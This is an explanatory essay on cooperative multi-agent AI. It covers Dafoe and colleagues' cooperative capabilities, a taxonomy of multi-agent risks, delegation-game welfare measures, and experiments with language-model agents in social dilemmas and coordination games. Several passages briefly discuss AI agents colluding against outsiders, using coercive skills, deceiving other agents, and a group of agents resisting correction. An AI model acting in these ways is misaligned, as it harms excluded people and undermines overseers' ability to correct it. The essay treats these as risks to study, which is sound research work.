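**Understanding** means taking account of the consequences of one's actions and of what others will do, believe and want. Suppose two researchers, Rosa and Carl, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Carl prefers C whatever Rosa does. Rosa likes both problems equally but wants to work with Carl, so she gets a payoff of 1 if their choices match. She gets −0.1 for working on C alone and 0 for working on D alone.

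If q is the probability that Carl chooses D, then C is worth (1 − q) − 0.1q to Rosa and D is worth q. She will choose D if q is above 1/2.1, or about 48%. If she chooses D by mistake, she gets 0 instead of 1, and Carl gets 0.5 instead of 1. Once she knows what Carl prefers, the problem disappears. A self-driving car needs a similar understanding to tell whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it.

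**Communication** helps when knowing one another's preferences isn't enough. In their version of the Stag Hunt, each hunter gets 1 if both hunt the stag and 0 for hunting hare, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone loses 1.2. A hunter should choose the stag only if she is at least 55% sure her partner will too. If she can announce "stag" and her partner believes her, both will hunt it, and neither has a reason to do otherwise. Similarly, a self-driving car could warn the cars behind it about debris, as long as different manufacturers' systems share a vocabulary.

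Talk is less useful when interests conflict. In the game of Chicken, for example, either driver can announce that she will go straight, and the other can pretend not to hear.

**Commitment** is needed when agents have all the relevant information and would still break a promise. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, one solution is a conditional commitment. Suppose company A's agent can bind itself to hold back if and only if B's agent does. B's agent can then earn its company 3 by holding back or 1 by fishing hard, so it holds back. An unconditional commitment would not work, because B's agent could fish hard and earn 4.

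Conditional commitments are usually harder to make than unconditional ones, because an agent has to bind itself to a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which participating US states promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only if enough other states do the same. Agents can also commit by staking their reputations, signing contracts, handing decisions to a trusted third party, or using tamper-proof hardware. In traffic, one car might let another into its lane only if the second car can commit to moving on.

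**Institutions** are the rules, norms and conventions that shape the game. Some start informally and become more formal. For example, people on a file-sharing network may refuse to share with those who give nothing in return, and the network's designers may then build in slower service for those users. For self-driving cars, an institution might be a system of congestion charges.

An institution can also link one game to the next. If the fishing companies meet every season, each agent can play tit-for-tat, which means holding back at first and then copying what the other did the season before. With the payoffs above, neither agent gains by departing from this strategy if its company values next season's profit at least a third as much as this season's. Each agent still needs to expect the other to play tit-for-tat, and a shared norm can create that expectation.

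The four capabilities overlap, since a good institution often improves the other three. Few conditional commitments would be credible without courts, reputations or some other structure to enforce them. Dafoe and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that designing institutions is harder and more important than cooperating within existing ones.

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

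Better cooperation makes the cooperating agents better off by definition, but it can harm everyone else. Criminals cooperate when they use reputation systems to trade with one another, as do bidders who rig an auction and students who share answers in an exam. Dafoe and colleagues also gave the example of collusion between firms, and cited early research suggesting that pricing algorithms might collude even without explicit communication.

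The skills agents use to cooperate are also useful for coercion. An agent that understands another's preferences also knows what to threaten. An agent that learns to recognise honest messages in a mixed-motive setting also learns how to make a lie convincing, and a device that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. These dual uses are hard to separate because cooperation often depends on coercion. Contracts, for example, work partly because courts punish people who break them. Competition between groups has also been one of the main reasons people learned to cooperate within groups, so training methods that rely on such competition may teach agents both to cooperate and to coerce.

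Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless proposed that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall. They gave three reasons. First, cooperation's direct effect is positive, and only its side effects can be harmful. Second, improvements in coercive skill tend to cancel out, just as two evenly matched chess players stay evenly matched if both train, while improvements in cooperative skill add up. Third, larger cooperative structures seem to have outperformed smaller, parasitic ones in both biology and history, from the first multicellular organisms to modern states.

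The second reason works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive capabilities, Dafoe and colleagues relied on deterrence, observing that nuclear weapons have not made the world more destructive because the leaders who have them have become more careful. That is weak evidence, since one nuclear war could reverse the pattern. The historical argument is also about which structures succeeded, and a successful empire may have been bad for the people it excluded or conquered.

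The first reason depends heavily on the words "widely shared". ARCHES raised the possibility that machines would cooperate with one another and leave people out, in which case that reason would offer people little comfort. Dafoe and colleagues did not claim to have settled the question, but they suggested looking for skills that favour cooperation over coercion. For example, a contract needs the consent of everyone it binds, whereas one party can make a threat alone. An agent can also ignore an ordinary communication channel if listening does more harm than good.

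### From a workshop to a foundation

Dafoe and colleagues prepared the paper for a December 2020 workshop on cooperative AI at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. In a statement of aims published that September, the organisers had listed much the same capabilities and warned of exclusion, collusion and coercion. On 4 May 2021, Dafoe and several co-authors made the case to a wider scientific audience in a *Nature* comment, *Cooperative AI: Machines must learn to find common ground*.

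The comment also announced a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, to which a Swiss nonprofit, the Center on Emerging Risk Research, had committed $15 million. Its prospective trustees included Dafoe, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The foundation's first major grant, of $500,000, went to a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, where Vincent Conitzer was to develop a version of game theory suited to advanced AI agents. The Swiss nonprofit provided another $3 million for the laboratory. Some later grants addressed the dual-use problem. One pays Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, to develop ways of measuring AI systems' coercive capabilities.

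The foundation now also funds work on large populations of agents. In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offered individual grants of up to $1 million. (ARIA is a British government research agency.) The call has four priorities:

- building realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces
- studying how networks of agents gain new capabilities or become unstable
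- testing the protocols that agents use to establish identity, reputation and commitments
- finding ways to monitor groups of agents after deployment and limit the harm they do

The third priority continues the 2020 work on commitment and institutions. The others focus more on controlling groups of agents than on making each agent better at cooperating. According to the foundation, one principal still controls all the agents in most multi-agent systems, but systems with many principals are beginning to appear. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) acknowledged that the company had spent the past decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe.

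### A taxonomy of multi-agent risks

The foundation's emphasis on risk was already clear in its first technical report, published in February 2025. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classified the ways groups of advanced agents can fail. Its 44 authors included Clifton and several of Dafoe's co-authors on the 2020 paper.

Hammond and colleagues named David Manheim's 2019 work as the closest precursor to their own. Manheim attributed failures among several parties to over-optimisation, in which a system pursues its target so hard that it stops behaving as its designers intended. This can happen, for example, when conditions change or the system measures its target badly. Hammond and colleagues found this account helpful for some risks but thought it did not fit others.

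Their own classification asks whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' goals agree.

| Failure mode | Do people want cooperation? | The agents' goals | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Yes | The same | The agents fail to act well together |
| Conflict | Yes | Different but overlapping | The agents miss a Pareto improvement |
| Collusion | No | Any goals that let them gain by cooperating | The agents cooperate anyway |

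"Conflict" is much broader here than in ordinary speech. It covers a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid, but also the case of the fishing companies, which never threatened each other. The first two failure modes exclude cases where agents' goals are completely opposed, because cooperation can fail only if the agents could have gained from it.

Hammond and colleagues thought miscoordination would probably become less common as AI progressed, because more capable agents should be better at communicating and predicting one another. It could still persist where agents must act in a split second. They thought conflict and collusion could get worse, because these arise from the agents' incentives, which more capable agents may pursue more effectively.

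The classification excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, including ordinary misalignment. Hammond and colleagues did not dismiss such risks, but they argued that aligning each agent with its own principal cannot prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. Collusion is even harder to describe in one-to-one terms, because if two sellers' agents keep prices high, both sellers may be pleased while their customers have grounds for complaint. Miscoordination is easier to describe in those terms when all the agents serve one principal, who can object that together they are not doing what she wants.

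Seven risk factors can contribute to these failures, largely regardless of what the agents want:

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things, which can lead to deception, mistakes or conflict |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or connection alters the behaviour of the whole group |
| Selection pressures | Training, or users' choices between products, favours agents with undesirable traits |
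| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and create feedback loops that are hard to predict |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises, so they lose gains that all of them want |
| Emergent agency | Harmless systems combine into a group with new capabilities or goals |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers can use many agents at once, or spread an attack from one agent to others |

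One factor can lead to several failures. For example, private information can make agents with the same goal miscoordinate and can make rivals fight. The factors overlap, and Hammond and colleagues did not claim the list was complete.

Information asymmetries and commitment problems correspond closely to understanding, communication and commitment, three of the capabilities from 2020. Most of the other factors come from the study of complex systems and computer security, and making agents better negotiators would not necessarily remove them. A group of agents could spread an error through a network, or develop a dangerous capability that none of its members has, even if the agents never failed to reach an agreement.

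## Why agents that serve their own principals can still produce a bad joint result

Hammond and colleagues' taxonomy lists ways groups of agents fail but doesn't measure how much their principals lose. The delegation game, a model that Sourbut and colleagues introduced in 2024, can be used to measure that loss. It pairs each principal with her own agent, which makes every decision for her. Each combination of the agents' choices has one set of payoffs for what the agents are pursuing and another for what the principals get.

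The model's measure of a result is the principals' average payoff. Welfare regret is the difference between the highest average they could have got and the one they got.

### Two cars and two roads

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn (A) and a beachfront road (B). A is worth 6 and B is worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on A or 2 on B. For now, we assume that each passenger has the same payoffs as her car.

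| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on A whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to take A. The passengers then get 3 on average. If the cars split up, the average would be 4, so welfare regret is 1.

This case differs from that of the fishing companies in that splitting up is not a Pareto improvement, because the passenger on the beachfront road gets 2 instead of 3. Both passengers would gain if a coin toss decided who took A, since each could then expect 4. They would also gain if the passenger on A paid 2 to the other.

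### Measuring control and cooperation

Sourbut and colleagues use two measures for control, which concerns one agent and its principal, and two for cooperation among the agents.

**Individual alignment** is how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's. Comparing the raw payoffs would be misleading, because two sets of numbers can express the same preferences on different scales, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit express the same temperatures. Each set therefore has to be normalised, which means shifting it so that it is centred on zero and then dividing it by its overall size. Two normalised sets are identical exactly when they express the same preferences. If a is the agent's normalised set and p is the principal's, then:

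individual alignment = 1 − ½ × (distance between a and p)

The result is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones. In the original example, the first passenger likes the beachfront more than her car does. The table shows how to calculate the distance between their preferences.

| Car 1, car 2 | Car 1's payoff | Normalised | Passenger 1's payoff | Normalised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
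| A, A | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| A, B | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A | 2 | −1/3 | 4 | 1 | 4/3 |
| B, B | 0 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

If we use the largest gap as the distance, which keeps the arithmetic simple, the first car's individual alignment with its passenger is 1 − ½ × 4/3, or 1/3, and the second car's is 5/6. One-to-one alignment would solve the whole problem here. If the first car had its passenger's tastes, it would take the beachfront road while the second took the autobahn, and both passengers would get their best possible results.

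**Individual capability** is how well an agent pursues its own preferences, given what the other agents do:

individual capability = (what it gets − the worst it could get) / (the best it could get − the worst it could get)

If car 2 is on A, car 1 can get 3 on A or 2 on B. It scores 1 for choosing A, 0 for choosing B, and ½ for tossing a coin.

**Collective alignment** compares each agent's normalised payoffs with those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the total. Agents with stronger preferences count for more. The two cars score 1/3 because each wants the autobahn to itself but neither wants to crowd the beachfront.

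**Collective capability** measures how far the agents move from the worst equilibrium towards the best available result. If both cars respond perfectly as individuals, their collective capability is 0 when both take A, ½ when they achieve an average of 3.5, and 1 when they reliably split up. The measure is the same whether they manage this through promises, norms or a contract.

Sourbut and colleagues proved that these measures are independent. Whatever values three of them take, the fourth can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the game. So even perfect scores for individual alignment and capability don't determine how well the agents will cooperate.

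### How large can the loss be?

The paper's Lemma 2 shows that even when every agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and perfectly capable individually, a game's only equilibrium can leave the principals with almost none of what they could have gained.

The proof uses a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs depend on a small positive number, x:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
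| **Player 1 cooperates** | 1 − x/2, 1 − x/2 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1, 0 | x/2, x/2 |

An agent gets 1 if it defects against a cooperator and 1 − x/2 if it cooperates too. If the other agent defects, it gets x/2 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Capable agents with their principals' preferences therefore both defect, and each principal gets x/2 instead of the 1 − x/2 that mutual cooperation would give. The regret is 1 − x. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, so if x = 0.01, the principals lose 99% of the range. By the same calculation, the fishing companies lost half of the range and the passengers lost a sixth.

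Similar goals may not prevent a bad joint result. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a price between $2 and $100. Both receive the lower price, except that the player who named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. Both would do well by naming $100, but each gains by undercutting the other by a dollar, and the only equilibrium is for both to name $2. Their payoffs never differ by more than $4, so with a wide enough range of prices their interests are nearly identical. Sourbut and colleagues used a version of this game to show that regret can approach its maximum even as collective alignment approaches 1.

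Hammond and colleagues cited this work, among others, when they wrote that capable, aligned agents with arbitrarily similar objectives may produce arbitrarily disastrous outcomes. But the lemmas measure the loss as a share of what is at stake in the game, so whether a large loss is also a large harm depends on what people delegate. If they delegate the choice of a route home, losing 99% of the difference between a fast and a slow drive is not a disaster.

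### Welfare bounds and simulations

The paper's main theorem sets an upper limit on welfare regret, which is the sum of four parts:

- a cost of misalignment between agents and principals, which is zero if individual alignment is perfect
- a cost of individual mistakes, which is how much lower the worst equilibrium becomes when agents choose imperfectly
- a cost of failing to cooperate, which is (1 − collective capability) × (best available welfare − welfare in the worst equilibrium)
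- a remainder for differences between how agents and principals weigh one another's gains

The middle two are also multiplied by a factor that converts the agents' payoff scale into the principals'. If the two cars have the same payoffs as their passengers and never make individual mistakes, only the cost of failing to cooperate is left. If they don't cooperate at all, the limit is (1 − 0) × (4 − 3) = 1, which is exactly what their passengers lose.

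The remainder matters because even perfect scores on control and collective capability don't guarantee the best average outcome for the principals. Suppose one agent counts its principal's gains in cents and another counts in dollars. Each is perfectly aligned with its principal, but if they cooperate to maximise the sum of their counts, they will give up almost a dollar of the second principal's money to earn the first principal one cent. The result is Pareto-optimal but can heavily favour the first principal.

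Another bound covers collective alignment. Ideally, each passenger would have the autobahn to herself, for an average of 6, but the best average they can achieve is 4. Sourbut and colleagues proved that the gap between such an ideal and the best achievable average can't exceed an amount proportional to 1 − collective alignment. For the cars, this amount is 3 × (1 − 1/3) = 2, which again equals the gap.

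The paper also tests the theory on random games with about ten outcomes each, holding three measures at 0.9 while varying the fourth and generating 25 games at each step. The principals' average welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the paper attributes to how easily agents can coordinate in small games. In games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, welfare still depended on every measure, although the bounds were looser. The simulations confirm how the measures are related, but random payoffs cannot show how often real deployments resemble a prisoner's dilemma.

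In another test, Sourbut and colleagues tried to estimate the measures from samples of 100 random games of each size, with up to 10,000 outcomes. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. Agents that never cooperate well don't reveal what they could have achieved, and watching each agent alone doesn't show how well they would do together. A developer who tests only individual agents would face the same problem.

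### Can one-to-one alignment express the loss?

The argument that it cannot has four premises:

1. To assess one-to-one alignment, one looks at a principal and her agent, and treats everything else, including other agents, as the agent's environment.
2. The agent is at fault only if it could have served its principal better by doing something else that was open to it.
3. When both cars take A, neither could have served its own passenger better.
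4. The passengers are nevertheless worse off, on average, than if the cars had split up.

The loss therefore occurs without a fault in either pair. Without the congestion penalty, A would be worth 6 to each car even if both took it. Each pair would have the same perfect scores as before, but the regret would be zero. Someone who knew only those scores could not tell which game the cars were playing.

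The fourth premise is less secure than it looks because it depends on adding up different people's payoffs. The passenger who would have to take the beachfront road might deny that splitting up was better. The prisoner's dilemma in Lemma 2 avoids this problem because both principals end up worse off than if their agents had cooperated.

Defenders of one-to-one alignment can also change the argument's assumptions about who the principal is, what the agents can do, or what the principals want.

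### Making society the principal

Suppose both cars serve the public, which wants the highest total for the two passengers. The total is 6 if both cars take A and 8 if they split up. If one car is on A, the other should take B, and it fails its principal if it doesn't. The loss is now an ordinary one-to-one failure, so this objection works formally.

The cars still have to decide which of them takes B. If they are identical and cannot communicate, the best each can do is take A with 80% probability, which gives the passengers an average of only 3.2.

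Finding out what "the public" wants is a deeper difficulty. Suppose a planning system asks each passenger what A is worth to her, then chooses the routes with the highest reported total. If both honestly say 6, the system tosses a coin for A, and each gets 4 on average. If one says 12 and the other says 6, the first gets A to herself, worth 6, and the other gets 2. But if both say 12, the reported total is highest with both on A, and each gets 3. Each passenger does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does, so the congestion returns and they face a prisoner's dilemma over what to report.

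This is a general problem. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) extends the human-and-robot game to several humans and derives an impossibility result from a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. The theorem covers procedures that choose among at least three outcomes without using chance. Under any such procedure, unless one person dictates the result, someone's best vote will sometimes depend on how others vote.

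Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) found a way around this in one setting, in a follow-up with the same main title. People first work for themselves while the robot watches and infers their preferences, and then the robot acts to increase their combined reward. If people earn a large enough share of their rewards through their own work, they lose more than they gain by pretending to have other preferences, so they reveal their real ones. But this safeguard weakens as people leave more of the work to machines.

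Commercial AI systems don't yet solve the problem either. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which they train a model on people's ratings of its answers. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), this method largely leaves open how to combine conflicting preferences. The paper offers a partial remedy. If each person's preferences are a weighted sum of a fixed set of features, developers can calculate the policy that maximises total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. It illustrates this with real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations and chatbot answers.

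Even a perfect method of aggregation works only if someone can impose it on every agent. Suppose only one of the two cars serves the public. The other takes A, so the public-minded car takes B. The average is 4, as intended, but the public-minded car's passenger gets 2, and an ordinary car would have got her 3. She has a good reason to switch brands, and if she does, both cars will be back on A.

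In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of switching. They asked three language models to write strategies for assistants that were either selfish or public-spirited, then turn them into code. The games involved contributing to a public good, preventing a shared disaster, and harvesting a common resource. In each simulation, 512 users played in groups and tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. The table shows total welfare after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best possible).

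| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% |
| Shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, only 9–19% of users still had public-spirited assistants at the end. The assistants were anonymous and couldn't communicate, and the users cared only about their earnings, so these figures are not forecasts. They do show that unchecked competition between users can leave few of them with public-spirited assistants.

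Having one designer is realistic within a single company. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent. In another, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, and none can control the whole system. In the most open, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Making society the principal is easiest in the first setting, but Reid and colleagues expected agents to interact increasingly across organisational boundaries.

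### Would competent agents simply cooperate?

If both fishing companies would gain from a quota, an agent that fails to arrange one may seem incompetent. On this view, Lemma 2 describes agents that are good at playing a fixed game but too limited to change it.

Sourbut and colleagues largely accept this. They say that the only thing to do in a true prisoner's dilemma is defect, and that agents with better cooperative abilities would not be in one. But agents need more than intelligence to change the game. Suppose the two cars agree to toss a coin, with the loser taking B and getting 2. The loser can still get 3 by taking A, so the agreement won't hold unless something makes the loser keep its word, and both cars can work this out in advance. In a game played only once, the objection therefore holds only if the agents can make binding agreements.

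In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such arrangements help. They told six versions of language models from 2024 and 2025 to each maximise its own points. The models made more than 50,000 decisions across four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the Traveller's Dilemma. Without the arrangements, the recent models defected almost every time, and only the oldest, GPT-4o, often cooperated. The models that defected were doing what their principals had asked, since their instructions mentioned only their own points.

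The researchers then added arrangements that could make cooperation worthwhile. In the table, 0% is the result if everyone defects and 100% is the result if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after simulated users moved to the more successful models.

| Arrangement | Average result | After users switched models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners each round, with records of their past play and their partners' | 23% | – |
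| New partners each round, with records of their past play only | 32% | – |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that acts for those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments that depend on actions | 80% | 100% |

The agents designed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. This supports the objection, because capable but selfish agents found good deals once they had a way to enforce them. Repeated play also worked fairly well without any binding agreement. But when partners changed, the agents recovered less than a third of the possible gain.

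Competition between users also had the opposite effect from the one Willis and colleagues found. It rewarded cooperation when contracts, mediators or repeated play were available, and selfishness otherwise. Tewolde and colleagues proved that all of these arrangements can support cooperation among rational players but don't guarantee it, because universal defection remains an equilibrium.

Competence matters, but much of what makes it effective lies outside any one agent. One-to-one alignment research could produce agents eager to sign a quota without producing anyone to enforce it. Critch and Christiano later disputed, among other things, whether capable AI systems would build the necessary institutions in time.

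### What if people care about one another?

Most people care about more than their own payoff. If each passenger also cares about the other, an aligned car will take this into account and may leave the autobahn free. How much the passengers have to care about each other for this to happen depends on the game.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, asked what share of the total welfare must be added to each player's payoff to make the result with the highest total an equilibrium. This share is a player's gain from departing from that result divided by the resulting fall in total welfare. When the cars split up, the one on B can gain 1 by moving to A, which lowers the total from 8 to 6, so the share is 1/2.

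The same figures show how much weight each person must give another's payoff, relative to her own. This weight is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the group's loss. The table includes a public goods game like the one in Willis and colleagues' simulation, in which each contribution of 1 is doubled and shared equally.

| Game | Player's gain | Group's loss | Weight needed on each other person |
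|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Two fishing companies | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Dilemma in Lemma 2, with x = 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.5% |
| Public good, 4 people | 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| Public good, 64 people | 0.97 | 1 | 49% |

The objection is strong against Lemma 2. The principals lose almost everything in that game only because each agent takes a tiny gain that causes the other side an enormous loss. If the principals cared about each other even 1% as much as about themselves, aligned agents would cooperate. So a large loss is not always hard to prevent.

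But in a public goods game with 64 people, each person has to care about each of the other 63 about half as much as she cares about herself. Few people care that much about strangers. Apt and Schäfer also showed that for some games, including a standard model of overuse of a shared resource, no finite share of the total welfare is enough. If fishing companies can vary their catch continuously, a company that catches slightly more than the ideal amount clearly gains, while the total welfare barely falls. Greater concern for others will therefore reduce overfishing, but only complete impartiality will end it.

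Concern for others can also make the joint result worse if only some people have it. In simple games where each driver chooses a single road, more altruists generally help. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) proves that if delays rise in proportion to traffic, total delay when everyone is selfish is at most a third above the minimum, and that this maximum excess falls steadily to zero as the share of altruists rises. But *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) shows that in larger road networks, a mix of selfish human drivers and altruistic self-driving cars causes more congestion in the worst cases than an entirely selfish population would. The potential harm is greatest when exactly half of the traffic is altruistic. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown,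 2024) identifies when altruists are guaranteed to help.

Whether people's concern for one another is enough to prevent a bad joint result therefore depends on the particular game and population. Even if an agent perfectly reflects its principal's generosity, the joint result can still depend on how generous everyone else is.

### What the measures leave out

Welfare regret counts only the principals. If both cars save time by speeding past a school, the risk to the children doesn't appear in either principal's payoff, and the cars can have perfect scores on all four measures. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) suggests that people affected by an AI system can count as principals too. But the delegation game gives every principal exactly one agent, so it can't treat the children as principals unless they have agents of their own.

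The same restriction excludes a company with a fleet of robots and a committee that shares one system, which are two of the four settings in ARCHES. The principals also can't act for themselves once the game begins. The model therefore can't represent a passenger who takes the wheel, or a group of agents that resists correction even though each member would accept it.

Sourbut and colleagues also don't study how principals choose their agents in response to one another, which economists call strategic delegation. In Chicken, for example, a driver may do better with a car that is known never to swerve, even though she would much rather swerve than crash. She then has a reason to choose a car that doesn't share her preferences. If the other driver reasons the same way, the cars crash and both drivers get −10 with Clifton's payoffs.

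## Miscoordination: agents with compatible goals that fail together

The fishing companies lose money because each can gain at the other's expense, but agents can also fail when none of them would gain from another's loss. Miscoordination means that agents with compatible goals fail to act well together, and in the clearest cases their goals are identical. Hammond and colleagues give the example of teammates who win or lose a prize together, unlike rivals who each want it for themselves. They think such cases will arise mostly when one principal gives a job to several agents. Agents with different principals can still have nearly identical goals. If two self-driving cars share a road, a collision would harm both passengers far more than overtaking could benefit either.

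Agents miscoordinate when each would succeed alone, or with a familiar partner, but they fail together. An agent that cannot write working code will fail with or without a colleague, so its failure is incompetence rather than miscoordination. To detect miscoordination, researchers compare a group's result with that of one agent doing the whole job, or of agents that trained together.

### Choosing the same solution

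The fishing companies are stuck in their game's only equilibrium. Coordination problems usually have several equilibria, and the difficulty is getting everyone to choose the same one. Drivers are safe if everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, but not if some keep left and others keep right. Unlike in a game of pure conflict, playing an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee at least the equilibrium payoff, because the result depends on which equilibrium the partner has chosen.

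People often solve such problems with conventions. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles which of several alternatives people choose. Nobody gains by departing from a convention alone, but it helps only the people who share it.

Sometimes agents need to do different things, and being alike makes this harder. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a video of two Waymo self-driving cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Yielding works well with assertive human drivers, but two cars that yield to each other get stuck. Congestion can have the same cause. The two identical public-minded cars, for example, had no way to decide which should leave the autobahn.

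### Zero-shot coordination and other-play

Zero-shot coordination means working well with an unfamiliar partner without first practising together or agreeing on a plan. It became a research problem partly because of self-play, a standard training method in which an agent learns by playing every role itself. Both sides then learn the same conventions, however arbitrary, and the agent never trains with a partner who doesn't understand them.

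Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrated this with a game in *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers. They get 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. They have no way to tell the levers apart, so they can only choose at random, and their expected score is 0.1 points.

Now suppose one of the ten levers pays only 0.9. An agent trained by self-play never settles on that lever, because it can get 1 by always choosing one of the other nine. But a separately trained agent may settle on a different one of those nine.

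| Lever the agent chooses | Score with its training partner | Expected score with a stranger trained the same way |
|---|---|---|
| One of the nine that pay 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| The one that pays 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called other-play, which leads agents to choose the lever that pays 0.9. It uses the game's symmetries, or ways of swapping labels that leave the game unchanged. Here, the nine higher-paying levers are interchangeable, while the tenth is unique. During training, the agent plays with a copy of itself whose labels have been randomly shuffled in one of these ways. If the agent chooses lever 3, the copy is equally likely to choose any of the nine, so they match one time in nine. If the agent chooses the unique lever, the copy always does too.

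Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected score when the players use strategies π₁ and π₂. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a randomly chosen relabelling. Under other-play, the unique lever is the right choice as long as it pays more than 1/9 of a point.

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and rely on a limited number of hints. The colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them. Some agents were also trained to predict whether each of their cards was safe to play or discard.

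| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents were excellent players but still did very badly with new partners. In one pair, an agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play also helped with human partners, as twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

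Other-play removes only the conventions that its list of symmetries covers. Agents could still learn that any colour hint means "play your fifth card", since this survives any shuffling of the colours. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, also found that several incompatible strategies can tie for the best other-play score, and separate training runs may produce different ones. They proved that adding a tie-breaking rule solves the problem as they had formalised it. But zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so they concluded that the formal problem did not capture the original aim.

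### Language models and unfamiliar partners

Language models learn from human writing, so they share many conventions before they interact, but some of their conventions can still differ. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues report, two copies of GPT-3.5 had to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching from behind on a two-lane road. One copy had extra training on US rules, under which drivers move right, and the other on Indian rules, under which they move left. They blocked the vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training.

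The extra training made this result very likely, the models are now old, and real cars would normally follow local rules. The experiment is still a clear example of miscoordination, because either convention would have worked if both cars had followed it.

Hayler and colleagues tested newer models in a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, who is behind a wall, tries to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. If she ends the game instead, they gain 1 point, and if Bob declines to guess, they gain half a point.

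If Alice and Bob have agreed what the light means, they can always score 10. But "on" could equally well mean "cat" or "dog", so if they are strangers and Bob guesses, they score 0 on average. Removing the wall takes 5 points off their score but guarantees the 10, leaving them with 5, so a sensible Alice who has never met Bob should remove it.

Many models didn't. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that neither meaning was more natural than the other, then chose "on" for "cat" anyway to avoid the cost of the wall. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, concluded that the natural meaning was "dog". The researchers also asked models to write programs for playing both roles. These scored 9.75 on average when one program played both roles, but −0.51 when programs by different models played together.

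Shared language sometimes helps programs coordinate. In a similar game, the programs had to match the letters A and C to the numbers 1 and 2. Nearly all of them matched A to 1 and C to 2, so programs by different models averaged 9.5 out of 10, while the safe option scored only 8. The older methods could not have used the labels. But alphabetical order can change with the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

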